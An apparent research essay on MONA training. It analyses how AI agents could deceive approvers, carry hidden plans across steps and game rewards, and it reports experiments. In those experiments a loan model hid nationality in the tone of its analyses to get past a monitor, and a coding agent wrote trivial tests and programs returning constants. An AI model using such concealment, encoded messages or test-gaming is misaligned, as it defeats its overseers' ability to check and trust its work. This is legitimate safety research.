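Actions that look good to the approver can serve another plan. For example, an agent has to choose a supplier of printer paper for an office and has already looked at three suppliers' offers.

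| Supplier | Delivery time | Price score | Recycled-content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 days | 9 | 6 |
| Birch | 2 days | 8 | 4 |
| Cedar | 2 days | 5 | 9 |

The agent works in three steps, and the approver scores each one. It first sets the longest acceptable delivery time, then decides how much weight to give price and recycled content, and finally recommends the supplier with the highest weighted score. Its first two choices determine the winner:

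| | Price 70%, recycled content 30% | Price 50%, recycled content 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day limit | Alder (8.1) | Alder (7.5) |
| Two-day limit | Birch (6.8) | Cedar (7.0) |

Suppose the agent has somehow come to prefer Cedar. In its first trace, it works through the four combinations and finds that only one leads to Cedar. It proposes a two-day limit, citing the office's past paper shortages. It then proposes equal weights, citing the office's environmental policy. Finally, it applies these rules correctly and recommends Cedar. An approver could defend each step, and the last is entirely honest. The deception lies in the agent's actual reason for choosing the rules, which appears only in the trace.

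The approver could have caught this without reading the trace. MONA lets an approver research an action for as long as they like, and an approver who drew up the second table before approving the two-day limit would have seen what the limit could lead to. The office could also have made the agent set its rules before it saw the offers. Both precautions require someone to suspect, at the first step, that the delivery limit matters.

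Whether training encourages the scheme depends on whether later rewards carry back to earlier steps. Suppose the approver gives 0.80 to every option in the first two steps. At the third, it gives 0.80 to a recommendation of Alder or Birch, but 0.90 to Cedar because Cedar has an attractive brochure. Without discounting, the route to Cedar earns 2.50 and every other route earns 2.40, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to set the rules in Cedar's favour. Under MONA, the two-day and five-day limits both earn 0.80, so training favours neither.

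If the approver even slightly preferred the better rule, giving the five-day limit 0.82 because it keeps more suppliers in the running, MONA would steer the agent away from the scheme. Ordinary training would still favor the scheme, 2.50 to 2.42. If the brochure made no difference and every route earned the same, the scheme would not count as reward hacking, because it would earn the agent nothing extra. An agent that carried it out anyway would have to want Cedar for some reason other than the reward.

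### Two motives for deceiving the approver

An agent might deceive its approver to please them now or to get something later. These motives call for different safeguards, but people who worry about hidden reasoning often conflate them.

Whenever the approver scores the action, the agent is rewarded for pleasing the approver now. For example, the purchasing agent could exaggerate how often the office has run out of paper to make its two-day limit look wiser than it is. In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, without solving the general problem. A longer trace makes such deception easier because the agent has more opportunity to work out what the approver will accept. But the deception only has to last until the approver gives the score.

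MONA never rewards a payoff that comes after the step, so an agent whose only goal is what its training rewards has no reason to pursue one. But a real model can acquire other goals, because different goals may produce the same well-rewarded behaviour during training and lead to different behaviour only afterwards. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Such goals could come from several places. Developers try to give models a stable character. If they succeed, Farquhar and colleagues note, the model may pursue hacks that fit that character even though its reinforcement learning never encouraged them. A liking for Cedar could also come from the text the model first trained on.

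MONA's far-sighted approval may itself lead a model to care about what happens after the training episode. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power, Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes this more likely, even when the training uses short episodes to bring about long-term optimization. MONA looks much like this, since each step is in effect a very short episode, scored on how useful the action seems for the future. A model could learn to do whatever seems useful to the approver, or it could learn to want the future result. As long as the approver judges well, both earn the same scores, so the scores would not reveal which one the model had learned.

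Farquhar and colleagues accept that this is a problem in their blog post on MONA. They describe an agent that reasons about its own goals and construction, then picks a single action that commits its future selves to the course it prefers. The purchasing agent might add a line to the office's standing instructions to use a two-day limit and equal weights from now on. It would then need only one approval, and its later selves would choose Cedar by following those instructions.

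According to the MONA paper, reinforcement learning under MONA gives the agent no incentive to plan deception in its hidden reasoning, but training might, for other reasons, select an agent that thinks doing so is a great idea. The paper calls this concern reasonable, though it does not treat the outcome as inevitable. It also suggests that reinforcement learning gives developers finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than anyone has over how people relate to theirs.

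A commenter under the post compared MONA to an economic model in which each generation maximizes only its own welfare. The generations in that model can still come into conflict, and one may want to limit the next one's choices. An author replied that they hoped there would be little such conflict, because the approver is supposed to support long-term plans, but that it could arise if the approver were bad enough.

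### Ngo's objection to myopic training

The authors trace their concern largely to *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), an essay by AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo counts whatever the agent thinks during a step as part of its action, as MONA's definition of a step does. He mainly objects that myopic training limits how credit is assigned but not how far ahead the agent thinks.

He supports this with an equivalence. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. Whatever the approvals are, ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the same actions if its reward is

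$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

This reward is the approval for the agent's present action minus the best approval available at the next step. Suppose an action gets an approval of 0.7, the best action at the next and final step gets 0.9, and there is no discounting. The rewards are then −0.2 and 0.9, which add up to 0.7, the approval for the first action. Later approvals cancel if the agent takes the best-rated action at every later step, so an agent that maximizes the total ranks its present options exactly as the approver does.

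Ngo argues that the same kinds of thinking lead to successful actions under both kinds of training, because the same actions do well under both. If an agent must plan far ahead to learn which action is valuable, planning helps it under either method. He concludes that "myopic" training may produce agents that make long-term plans and are dangerous for the same reasons as any others.

The equivalence is correct, but it shows less about incentives than about thinking. For the purchasing agent, this reward gives 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 for choosing the weights that let Cedar win, then 0.90 for recommending Cedar. The total is 0.80, the same as for any other supplier, so the agent gains nothing by steering itself into a situation where the approver is easy to impress. Nobody would write such a reward by hand. The agent does gain from the scheme under a reward that people actually use, which adds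 up the scores without subtracting anything.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, made a similar argument in the discussion under Ngo's essay. He agreed that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks myopically, but he did not regard myopic thinking as the main benefit. He cared more that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic strategy the best one, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat-racing agent that went in circles instead of racing. A person rating each move would not have approved of the circling.

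Ngo also doubted that an approver could be both far-sighted and hard to manipulate. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and so reads the propaganda and is swayed by it. If the supervisor cannot predict the book in that much detail, they cannot reward plans that depend on such detail either. Someone supervising the design of a rocket would have to see months in advance why it needs particular nuts and bolts. Byrnes raised the same difficulty with his question to the bolt supplier.

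The MONA paper largely accepts this trade-off and gives up some capability. But the problem with the novel arises when approvers look very far ahead, and it would arise even if the agent wrote no reasoning. The purchasing agent's approver, by contrast, did not look far enough ahead to see what the delivery limit would do.

In one remark directly about traces, Ngo thinks that a supervisor can, in principle, immediately judge whether an agent is thinking the right kinds of thoughts, such as whether it is making a manipulative plan. In practice, he would still like to penalize a plan retrospectively if it changes a great deal when the supervisor starts to pay more attention, because that suggests the original plan was manipulative. MONA does not allow this, because the penalty would depend on what the agent did later.

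### What changes when the trace grows and the action does not

Three common replies to the worry about hidden reasoning are that a plan gains nothing from later rewards, that each later action also has to win approval, and that the designer can limit the effect of each step. These replies can seem quite strong when a model thinks for a hundred tokens before a small action, and less so when it thinks for a hundred thousand.

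The reply that a plan gains nothing from later rewards applies however long the agent thinks, because the MONA objective stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious software, while a simple scanner checks the code it sends. Ordinary reinforcement learning might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent will not learn to do this, even if the approver never thought of compression, because compressed code looks no better to the approver. A longer trace makes the agent more likely to think of compression but does not increase the approval it would get for compressing the code.

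This reply is about what training teaches, but an agent that already wants something else benefits from thinking longer. Farquhar and colleagues expect opaque strategies to have extra disadvantages, and at first this helps. The purchasing agent that wants Cedar chooses only among actions that favour Cedar, so it can't get more approval than the best action overall would. If it thinks briefly, it will often settle for an action that the approver likes slightly less, and training will push against it. If it thinks for long enough, it may find an action that serves its purpose without losing any approval, as the two-day limit did. A longer trace therefore weakens the training pressure against the plan, even though it creates no new reward for having one.

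A participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay argued that a dangerous course of action seemed unlikely, because each later action must also win approval and many roughly independent judgements would have to add up to it. Ngo replied that the judgements are not independent, because the supervisor evaluates every action by whether it leads to the same goal. A planning agent also chooses its actions for how they combine. The purchasing agent would arrive at Cedar a quarter of the time if it picked its rules at random from the acceptable ones, but it always arrives there because it plans.

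If the approver is indifferent between $k$ options at each of $n$ steps, there are $k^n$ acceptable sequences. With four options at each of three steps, there are 64. If each sequence serves the agent's private goal to a degree between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the best of $m$ sequences scores $m/(m+1)$ on average. An agent that has no time to compare sequences picks one at random and averages 0.5. If considering each sequence takes 200 tokens, the agent can compare five in a 1,000-token trace and average 0.83. In a 12,800-token trace it can compare all 64 and average 0.98. A longer trace wouldn't improve the result, because there are no more sequences to compare.

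So the need for repeated approval still limits what a scheming agent can achieve, but an agent that thinks long enough can achieve as much as approval allows. How much that is depends on how many acceptable options the approver leaves open. A choice between two delivery limits leaves very few, but even a twenty-word email leaves an enormous number, and the agent could use the rest of its hundred thousand tokens to look for wordings it would otherwise have missed.

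Limiting the effect of each step also still works, up to a point, because reasoning has no effect on the office until the agent acts. The approver can refuse to let the agent sign a three-year contract however long it has thought about it. But the two-day limit was a small step too. A long trace is most useful to a scheming agent when the agent has to find small actions that combine to have large effects. The MONA paper warns that, for agents far more capable than people, keeping steps small may be a severe constraint, and designers may not know how small is small enough.

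### How a plan gets from one step to the next

A plan that takes several steps will fail if it is no longer available to the agent by the second step. Whether it is available depends on what the developer does with earlier reasoning traces. Developers increasingly keep them, but their documentation describes deployed models, and training may be set up differently.

The current documentation for Claude treats a series of tool calls as a single turn that ends only when the model finishes its response to the user. Each tool result is a response from the environment, so by MONA's definition one turn can contain many steps. A trainer who gave the whole turn a single score at the end would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning across those steps. When developers return a tool result, Anthropic requires them to send back the reasoning that came before the call, complete and unmodified. If the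 purchasing agent set its delivery limit through a tool call, its analysis of the four combinations would still be in its context when it chose the weights.

Older Claude models discarded this reasoning when the user sent a new message. By default, the newest ones keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. The developer's software passes it back in encrypted form, and the model gets the full text while the developer sees a summary or an empty field. A model could therefore carry a plan from step to step in text that the developer's approvers cannot read. Nothing suggests that Claude does this, and keeping the reasoning does not reward the model for using it that way. But a model that already had such a plan would not need to hide it in its actions.

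OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) describes how o3 and o4-mini kept their reasoning between tool calls within a turn but lost it when the next turn began. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other developers, describes the same pattern.

Long tasks eventually fill a model's context window, so developers also summarize earlier text. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its compaction feature can condense older turns while keeping the most recent ones word for word. OpenAI has a compaction setting too. A summary may preserve a plan without preserving its purpose. An agent that followed an ordinary project note such as "Two-day limit agreed, equal weights next" would arrive at Cedar even if the summary never named it. If the approver can read the summary, though, it is far easier to check than a trace of a hundred thousand tokens, and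 a trainer could treat writing it as a step that needs approval.

Developers can also delete earlier reasoning with a setting described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, and switching models often has the same effect. For example, only Claude Mythos 5.2 can read Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, so any other model that takes over the conversation starts without it.

Deleting the reasoning doesn't necessarily stop a plan, because the preference behind the plan is in the model's weights. When the purchasing agent reaches its second step, it has the same model weights, the same three suppliers and a record of the two-day limit. It can continue the plan without remembering why it chose that limit, as long as it notices that equal weighting would now make Cedar win. This is easier than the problem it solved at the start because two combinations are left instead of four.

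How much deletion helps depends on how reliably the model would form the plan again. Suppose a scheme takes three steps and the model has a probability $p$ of forming the plan at each step. If the trace survives, the model has to form the plan only once, so the scheme goes ahead with probability $p$. If the developer deletes each trace and the earlier actions give no clue, the model has to form it three times, which has probability $p^3$. Deletion then reduces the risk from 10% to 0.1% for a passing idea with $p=0.1$, but only from 90% to 73% for a settled preference with $p=0.9$. Earlier actions usually give some clue, so the true reduction would be smaller in both cases.

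An action can also carry a deliberate message. Farquhar and colleagues built an environment, left out of their main results, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. One way the agents coordinated during exploration was for the one with the higher spending limit to open at 0.0001 and the other at 0.01, so that each bid revealed something about its bidder's limit. The agents later went back to ordinary bidding even though coordination earned them more reward, which Farquhar and colleagues attributed to problems with the learning set-up. These messages passed between two agents, but an agent could leave itself a similar message, for example by setting a delivery limit of 47 hours instead of two days.

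Deleting traces also hinders honest work. Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase the number of tokens a model produces. Anthropic doesn't say why, but this would be expected if the model has to work things out again. In OpenAI's tests, keeping the reasoning between tool calls improved results on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, by about 3%. This small gain suggests that the models could recover most of what they needed from the task and their earlier actions. A model that can do this for a programming problem could probably also recover a preference about paper suppliers.

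## The loan experiment, in which reasoning was a step of its own

The purchasing agent is invented, but in their Loan Applications study, one of two MONA experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues trained a real model that passed forbidden information from its written reasoning to a later decision. The model wrote an analysis before it acted, much as an agent writes a reasoning trace, but the analysis was a step of its own because a second model scored it separately. The study therefore compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which here amounts to separate scores with carry-back, to MONA, which uses separate approved steps.

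### An analysis, then a decision

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. In the first step, it received a short, invented application for a $5,000 loan, which gave the applicant's nationality, gender, age, income, expenses, occupation and education. The agent was prompted to think step by step and list the most important factors without saying anything about the decision. In the second step, it saw only its analysis, not the application, and answered only "accept" or "reject".

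The researchers built the data to give the model an incentive to use nationality. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. As a result, nationality always matches the label, while the rule based on income and expenses matches it only 70% of the time.

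A decision that matched the label earned 1 and any other decision earned −1, so an agent that is right with probability $p$ averages $2p-1$. An agent that ignores nationality does best by going by cash flow, which is right 70% of the time and so earns an average of 0.4. An agent that reliably averages more than 0.4 must be using nationality. In this made-up scenario, the researchers prefer the agent that earns 0.4 because it is fairer.

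A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how far the analysis discussed or alluded to nationality, and the researchers converted the rating into a penalty of up to 1. This monitor read everything the agent wrote, so the agent had no private scratchpad. But the monitor's prompt included only the analysis, not the application, so it could not check whether Welsh and English applicants were treated differently.

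This was a limited form of approval, because the monitor did not check whether an analysis would help anyone make a good decision. Lindner told Filan that the agent probably did well anyway because each application contained only five to ten relevant facts and the analysis had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly all of them. He agreed that long applications and short summaries would have led to worse decisions. He thought the obvious remedy would be to score the analysis for relevance as well.

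### What each kind of training taught

The researchers ran each method five times with different random seeds.

| Measure | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for decisions | well above 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Monitor penalty, out of 1 | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Change in reward when nationality is swapped | large fall | almost none |

For the swap, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the correct label the same. An agent that decides purely by nationality would fall from 1 to −1, and one that decides purely by cash flow would stay at 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent's large fall shows that nationality was causing its decisions, although its analyses almost never mentioned nationality.

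The agent conveyed the information through the tone of its analysis. When applicants had the same finances, it wrote more favourably about a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully about an English one. In the second step, it learned to act on this difference, even though the prompt told it to decide for itself regardless of any opinions in the analysis. The MONA agent's analyses were more neutral and kept closer to the facts in the application.

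Each slanted analysis looked normal by itself. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the study, Farquhar said that even a human reviewer would find the slant a little hard to detect without seeing both versions side by side. A reasoning monitor that reads one trace at a time can't make this comparison. The swap test compares both versions and works even if nobody knows how the agent passes the information on, but someone must first suspect that nationality affects the analysis.

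The hidden message also had to convey only one of two nationalities, and Lindner considers a single bit much more likely to slip through by accident than a message with more content. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to leak a fact through its reasoning, but not that it can teach a model to hide something as elaborate as the purchasing agent's plan.

The leak was still possible under MONA. It doesn't reward the agent for putting clues into the analysis, but the agent can still get more reward at the decision step by using any clues that are there. Filan asked why the agent didn't learn to exploit accidental differences, such as a summary being slightly more likely to mention dragons when the applicant is Welsh. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model too poor at decoding such clues, and said that harder optimization might still lead the agent to exploit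 them.

### Whether the two steps had to cooperate

The loan agent's success might not have depended on its two steps working together. It might simply have been writing slanted analyses that would sway any reader. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's analyses to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had no training on the task, and let it make the decisions. They then calculated

$$\text{learned decision advantage}=\frac{\text{agent's reward}-\text{frozen model's reward}}{\text{agent's reward}}$$

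If the agent earned 0.8 and the frozen model earned 0.6 from the same analyses, the advantage would be 25%.

Under ordinary training, the advantage started low and gradually rose to about 50%. The agent apparently began by exploiting how an untrained reader reacts to tone. Later it found signals that its own decision step could read better, which somewhat reduced the frozen model's performance. The researchers regard the early strategy as a single-step hack and the later one as a multi-step hack.

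The MONA agent also had an advantage of about 50%. Its analyses were neutral, so most of the skill was in making good decisions from them. A high advantage can therefore come from either a private code or ordinary competence, and the nationality swap is needed to distinguish them.

MONA prevented even the early strategy, which the researchers count as single-step. Because MONA doesn't carry reward from later steps back to earlier ones, a slanted analysis earns no extra reward, whether it sways every reader or only the agent itself.

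### Approval taken from another model's decision

The hack returned under MONA when the researchers used a frozen model's results as the approval. The frozen model decided on the loan from the analysis, and the agent quickly learned to encode nationality in the tone of the analysis again. The swap test confirmed that nationality was influencing decisions.

No reward passed back from the agent's own decision to its reasoning, so the agent had an incentive to cooperate with the frozen model rather than with its later self. In the notation used earlier, the trace's score $R_z$ now measured how well the frozen model could act on the trace, and a hidden clue improves that just as much.

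If a trainer sampled several answers from a finished trace and scored the trace by how many were correct, the training would still reward whatever hidden content made the answers correct.

### The flipped sign

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned a bonus for discussing nationality. Somewhat to their surprise, the results hardly changed. The agent under ordinary training still avoided mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone.

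If the mistake turned a penalty of up to 1 into a bonus of up to 1, an agent that discussed nationality openly could have received a reward of almost 2 per application, while one that only hinted could have received at most 1. Farquhar and colleagues think training still settled on hinting because the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that a model already produces, and this model hardly ever discussed nationality openly. They suspect that ordinary safety training had taught it to avoid any appearance of bias. The penalties in the main experiment fit this explanation, since a penalty below 0.002 means an average rating below 0.02 on the ten-point scale.

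The monitor therefore probably did not cause the concealment. OpenAI's models learned to hide their intent when trainers penalised them for revealing it, but the loan agent did so with no effective penalty. If a developer first teaches a model never to voice a certain consideration and later rewards results that depend on it, the model could learn to act on it silently, even if nobody trained it against a reasoning monitor. This was a single accidental run with one model and one sensitive topic, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

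If the monitor's score was almost always close to zero, $R_z$ contributed almost nothing to training. Ordinary training multiplied the trace's term by $R_z+R_a$, which was then nearly the same as $R_a$, the multiplier under action-only rating. MONA multiplied it by $R_z$, which was then nearly zero, as in unrewarded reasoning. In that case, the study's main comparison also comes close to comparing action-only rating with unrewarded reasoning, and suggests that scoring only the action can teach a model to hide information in its reasoning.

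However, the researchers scored the loan decision against a label that nationality predicted perfectly. An approver who judged only whether the decision looked sensible would not have known the label, so the agent might have gained nothing by slanting its analysis.

Given the flipped sign, the MONA agent might have behaved well only because it never tried anything else. Two results from other experiments count against this. In the coding experiment, both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. In the grid world with the camera, the researchers started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it needed to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. The researchers did not report a similar test on the loan task.

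### The coding experiment

The other language-model study, Test-driven Development, also used Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model already solved simple programming problems well, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the model explored.

In the two steps described earlier, the agent wrote ten tests, which a second model rated, and then wrote a program. Its main reward for the program was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed. It also lost 0.002 for every character of code. The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

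The researchers trained each method ten times on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that the agent had not written.

In the transcripts, both agents were writing better programs after 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinarily trained agent was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a text, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

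After about 500 steps, the agent under ordinary training was often writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. This program passes all ten tests and is eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which reduces the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the agent's programs returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

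The repeated test was correct, so it could still get a good rating. It brought more reward than a varied set of tests because of the program's reward, which only ordinary training passed back to the test-writing step.

Lindner told Filan that the length penalty helped prevent programs that merely list the expected answers, because such programs are long. But the penalty also made a program that does nothing slightly more attractive than one that works.

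This experiment involved even less reasoning than the loan task. The prompts for both steps included the instruction "Do not provide any reasoning", and any explanation around the code was not scored. The results provide a good deal of evidence about carry-back between actions, but almost none about how approval affects the reasoning behind an action.

### What neither experiment tested

No agent in either experiment had a hidden reasoning trace inside a step. The coding agent was instructed not to reason. The loan agent reasoned in its first step, but the monitor read all of that reasoning, and in its second step the agent could write only one word. Neither agent resembles a current agent that writes thousands of words its approver never sees and then takes an action the approver scores.

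The loan agent also lacked access to the original task in its second step, though such an agent normally has it. Nationality could reach the decision only through the analysis, so the agent had to encode it there to get the extra reward. A reasoning model still has the task in its context when it acts, so it could read the nationality directly from the application and leave its reasoning trace entirely neutral. A search for slanted reasoning would then find nothing.

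If the loan agent had written its analysis and decision in one response and received one score for the decision, the whole hack would have fallen within a single step, where MONA offers no protection. MONA succeeded on the loan task because the researchers made the reasoning and the decision separate steps and passed no reward between them.

Farquhar predicts the same kind of concealment wherever a chain of thought leads to a decision that is rewarded for correctness and the best answer depends on something the trainer wants the agent to avoid. This prediction does not come from experiments on reasoning models. Lindner said he would like to see follow-up work on training such models. He compared this training with the loan task, because scoring a chain of thought on how good it looks might remove visible misbehaviour but leave it in encoded form. He also wanted more realistic demonstrations.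 Training language models over several turns was much harder when the team ran its experiments, more than a year before the June 2025 interview.

### A later replication in the grid world

Independent tests of MONA seem to be rare. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world with the camera. Ordinary training led to the hack 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA. Heath confirmed these figures from data that MONA's developers had released, without repeating the full neural-network training, so they are not an independent measurement.

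In the new part of the work, a learned approver replaced the grid world's ideal one. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether the agent was heading for the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was heading for the hack, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

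This is weak evidence that MONA remains safe with an imperfect approver. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The second classifier also had examples of the hack to learn from, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the approver does not know what the hack looks like.

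Heath did not attempt the loan or coding tasks, so the evidence that MONA stops a language model from passing hidden information between steps still seems to come only from the team that developed MONA.

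## Approving every thought separately

In the loan experiment, the agent's whole analysis was one approved step. A trainer could instead have the approver score each thought in a reasoning trace separately, with each score reinforcing only that thought. The approver would then judge a few sentences at a time instead of twenty thousand words, and a good rating for an action would not reinforce the thoughts that came before it.

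### Christiano's reason for approving internal decisions

Christiano's 2014 essay on approval-directed agents gives a reason for extending approval to what happens inside the agent. Hugh, the overseer, will sometimes give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and an agent that simply maximizes his rating may find and take such actions. Christiano argued that the agent wouldn't try to exploit Hugh's errors if it also chose its calculations by Hugh's approval, presumably because Hugh wouldn't approve of calculations that look for them.

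One reader objected that approving every thought separately only moves Hugh's errors one level down. This is true of a thought that merely reads well, such as the disguised thought D in the earlier example, but separate approval at least prevents D from being rewarded for the action it leads to.

Christiano also saw that a system can't choose every step of its computation by approval. A program moves data between registers because that is its next instruction, and working out whether Hugh would approve of the move would itself require moving data. In a language model, the written thought is a natural smallest unit to approve, because an approver can read it.

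He expected an agent built from approved parts to make some decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and considered this an advantage. The purchasing agent example makes this less reassuring, since the agent reached its preferred supplier through three steps that any approver could defend.

### Biddulph's sketch for reasoning models

Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the MONA paper, adapted the idea to reasoning models in the 2025 comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. A human rater sees a problem, an intended solution, the trace so far and two possible next thoughts, and chooses the better thought. The rater should value understandability as well as progress, preferring a longer route on which every step makes sense to a thought that leaps to a correct conclusion in a way the rater can't follow. Biddulph has also proposed letting a model reason privately before each approved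 action.

Approving every thought in a long trace is too hard for an unaided human, so two AI debaters argue over the thoughts until the human rater is convinced. A debater might point out that an insightful-sounding thought only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that an irrelevant thought could contain a hidden message. Humans keep rating throughout training, and a judge model learns to imitate them. The debaters learn to convince the judge, and MONA's approver learns from the judge's scores.

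Biddulph thinks it fairly safe to assume that a human assisted by debaters can give useful feedback if the agent is not superhuman and the trace is under a million tokens. Beyond that, the rater may become so confused that the ratings no longer reflect what is useful. He still expects it to be harder to fool a rater about one thought than about the result of a weeks-long task.

Showing the rater the intended solution makes their job easier, but it limits the method to problems that someone has already solved. The rater may also mark down thoughts that lead towards a different solution.

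Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some evidence that debate helps. In experiments at Google DeepMind, one model solved mathematics problems, a second criticised each solution and a third judged it. Without the critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there, closing about 45% of the gap to training on the true answers.

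However, the critic also learned to game the judge, using bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs, accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of the critic's visible criticism. They put no limit on its hidden reasoning, so the debaters in a scheme like Biddulph's could end up doing the unrated thinking.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores reasoning line by line. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one at DeepMind on human judgements of whether the solution was correct so far. One of their training methods comes close to approving each step separately. A language model proposed 96 candidates for the next line and the researchers kept the one with the highest score, repeating this for up to 15 lines. They then trained the language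 model to imitate the finished solutions, in which no line had been chosen because of a later line's score.

The resulting model got 12.9% of grade-school problems wrong, and 3.8% of its correct answers contained a reasoning mistake. Another version, which chose whole solutions using a reward model trained only on final answers, had almost the same error rates, at 12.7% and 3.4%. The researchers were surprised to find that the predictions of reward models trained on final answers agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels. The comparison was also not entirely clean, because the researchers had few human labels and so started the process reward model from the weights of the one trained on final answers.

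At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when it could choose among many attempts. On recent science and mathematics exams, its success rate was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not use its scores to train the model that wrote them, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to maximize such scores.

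Developers of the 2025 reasoning models mostly did not reward each step separately. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers and proper formatting, and Kimi k1.5 largely for correct answers. DeepSeek's report on R1 gave three reasons for setting process reward models aside: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and a learned scorer invites reward hacking and then needs retraining.

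Researchers are still working on all three problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central challenge as getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a scorer that rewards plausible-looking steps can teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. Some groups now train step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), though this works only for steps those tools can check.

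Rubrics are another option. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge scores each step of a medical question-answering model on criteria such as how well the model appraises the evidence it has found. The score does not depend on the final answer, which suits MONA. But each step combines a thought with the search or answer that follows it, so the thought gets no score of its own.

### Scores computed from final answers

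The cheapest way to label a thought is to see where it leads. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, has a model continue from the thought several times and counts how many continuations reach the correct answer. With $N$ continuations from the text $z_{\le t}$, and $v^*$ as the correct answer, the score is

$$R_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{continuation } n \text{ from } z_{\le t}\text{ reaches } v^*\right]$$

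This approach is still popular. *MM-PRM* (2025) calls one version, which searches a tree of continuations, the most effective strategy. The labels are reasonably accurate. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46.

Scoring each thought by how often its continuations succeed is a problem for MONA even when the scores are accurate. Suppose a coding agent thinks, "The tests only use lists that are already sorted." Continuations from this thought pass the tests 90% of the time, because many of them return the list unchanged. Continuations from a thought about how to sort pass 60% of the time. The first thought therefore scores 0.9 and the second 0.6, so a trainer who reinforces each thought by its own score alone can still teach the agent to exploit the tests.

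The score estimates the reward that the action will earn later. If the model in training writes the continuations, the thought's multiplier $R_t$ has the same average as the $R_a$ it would get under action-only rating, but less noise. The score therefore restores the carry-back that the trainer removed from the update. Farquhar and colleagues name Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA's condition rules out.

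Before joining the MONA project, Biddulph had a similar idea: a weaker, frozen model would take over after each new thought, and the thought would be rewarded based on that model's success. He noted that this ties training more closely to real outcomes but may let the stronger model manipulate the weaker one into multi-step reward hacking, much as the loan agent manipulated its frozen decision-maker.

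### What the approver has to foresee

Two theorems in the MONA paper describe how well the method can perform when approval is exact. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ would go on to earn from situation $s$, and suppose that the approval for an action is the value of the situation it leads to:

$$r^A(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[v_\pi(s_{i+1})\right]$$

Theorem C.3 takes $\pi$ to be the best possible policy. The agent then chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and best achievable future reward. This is the standard condition for optimal behaviour, so a MONA agent is optimal even though it looks only one step ahead.

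In a reasoning trace, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next thought. Thoughts usually earn no immediate reward, so the ideal approval of a thought is the probability that the best possible reasoner would succeed if it continued from there. An approver who could estimate this for every thought would hardly need the agent.

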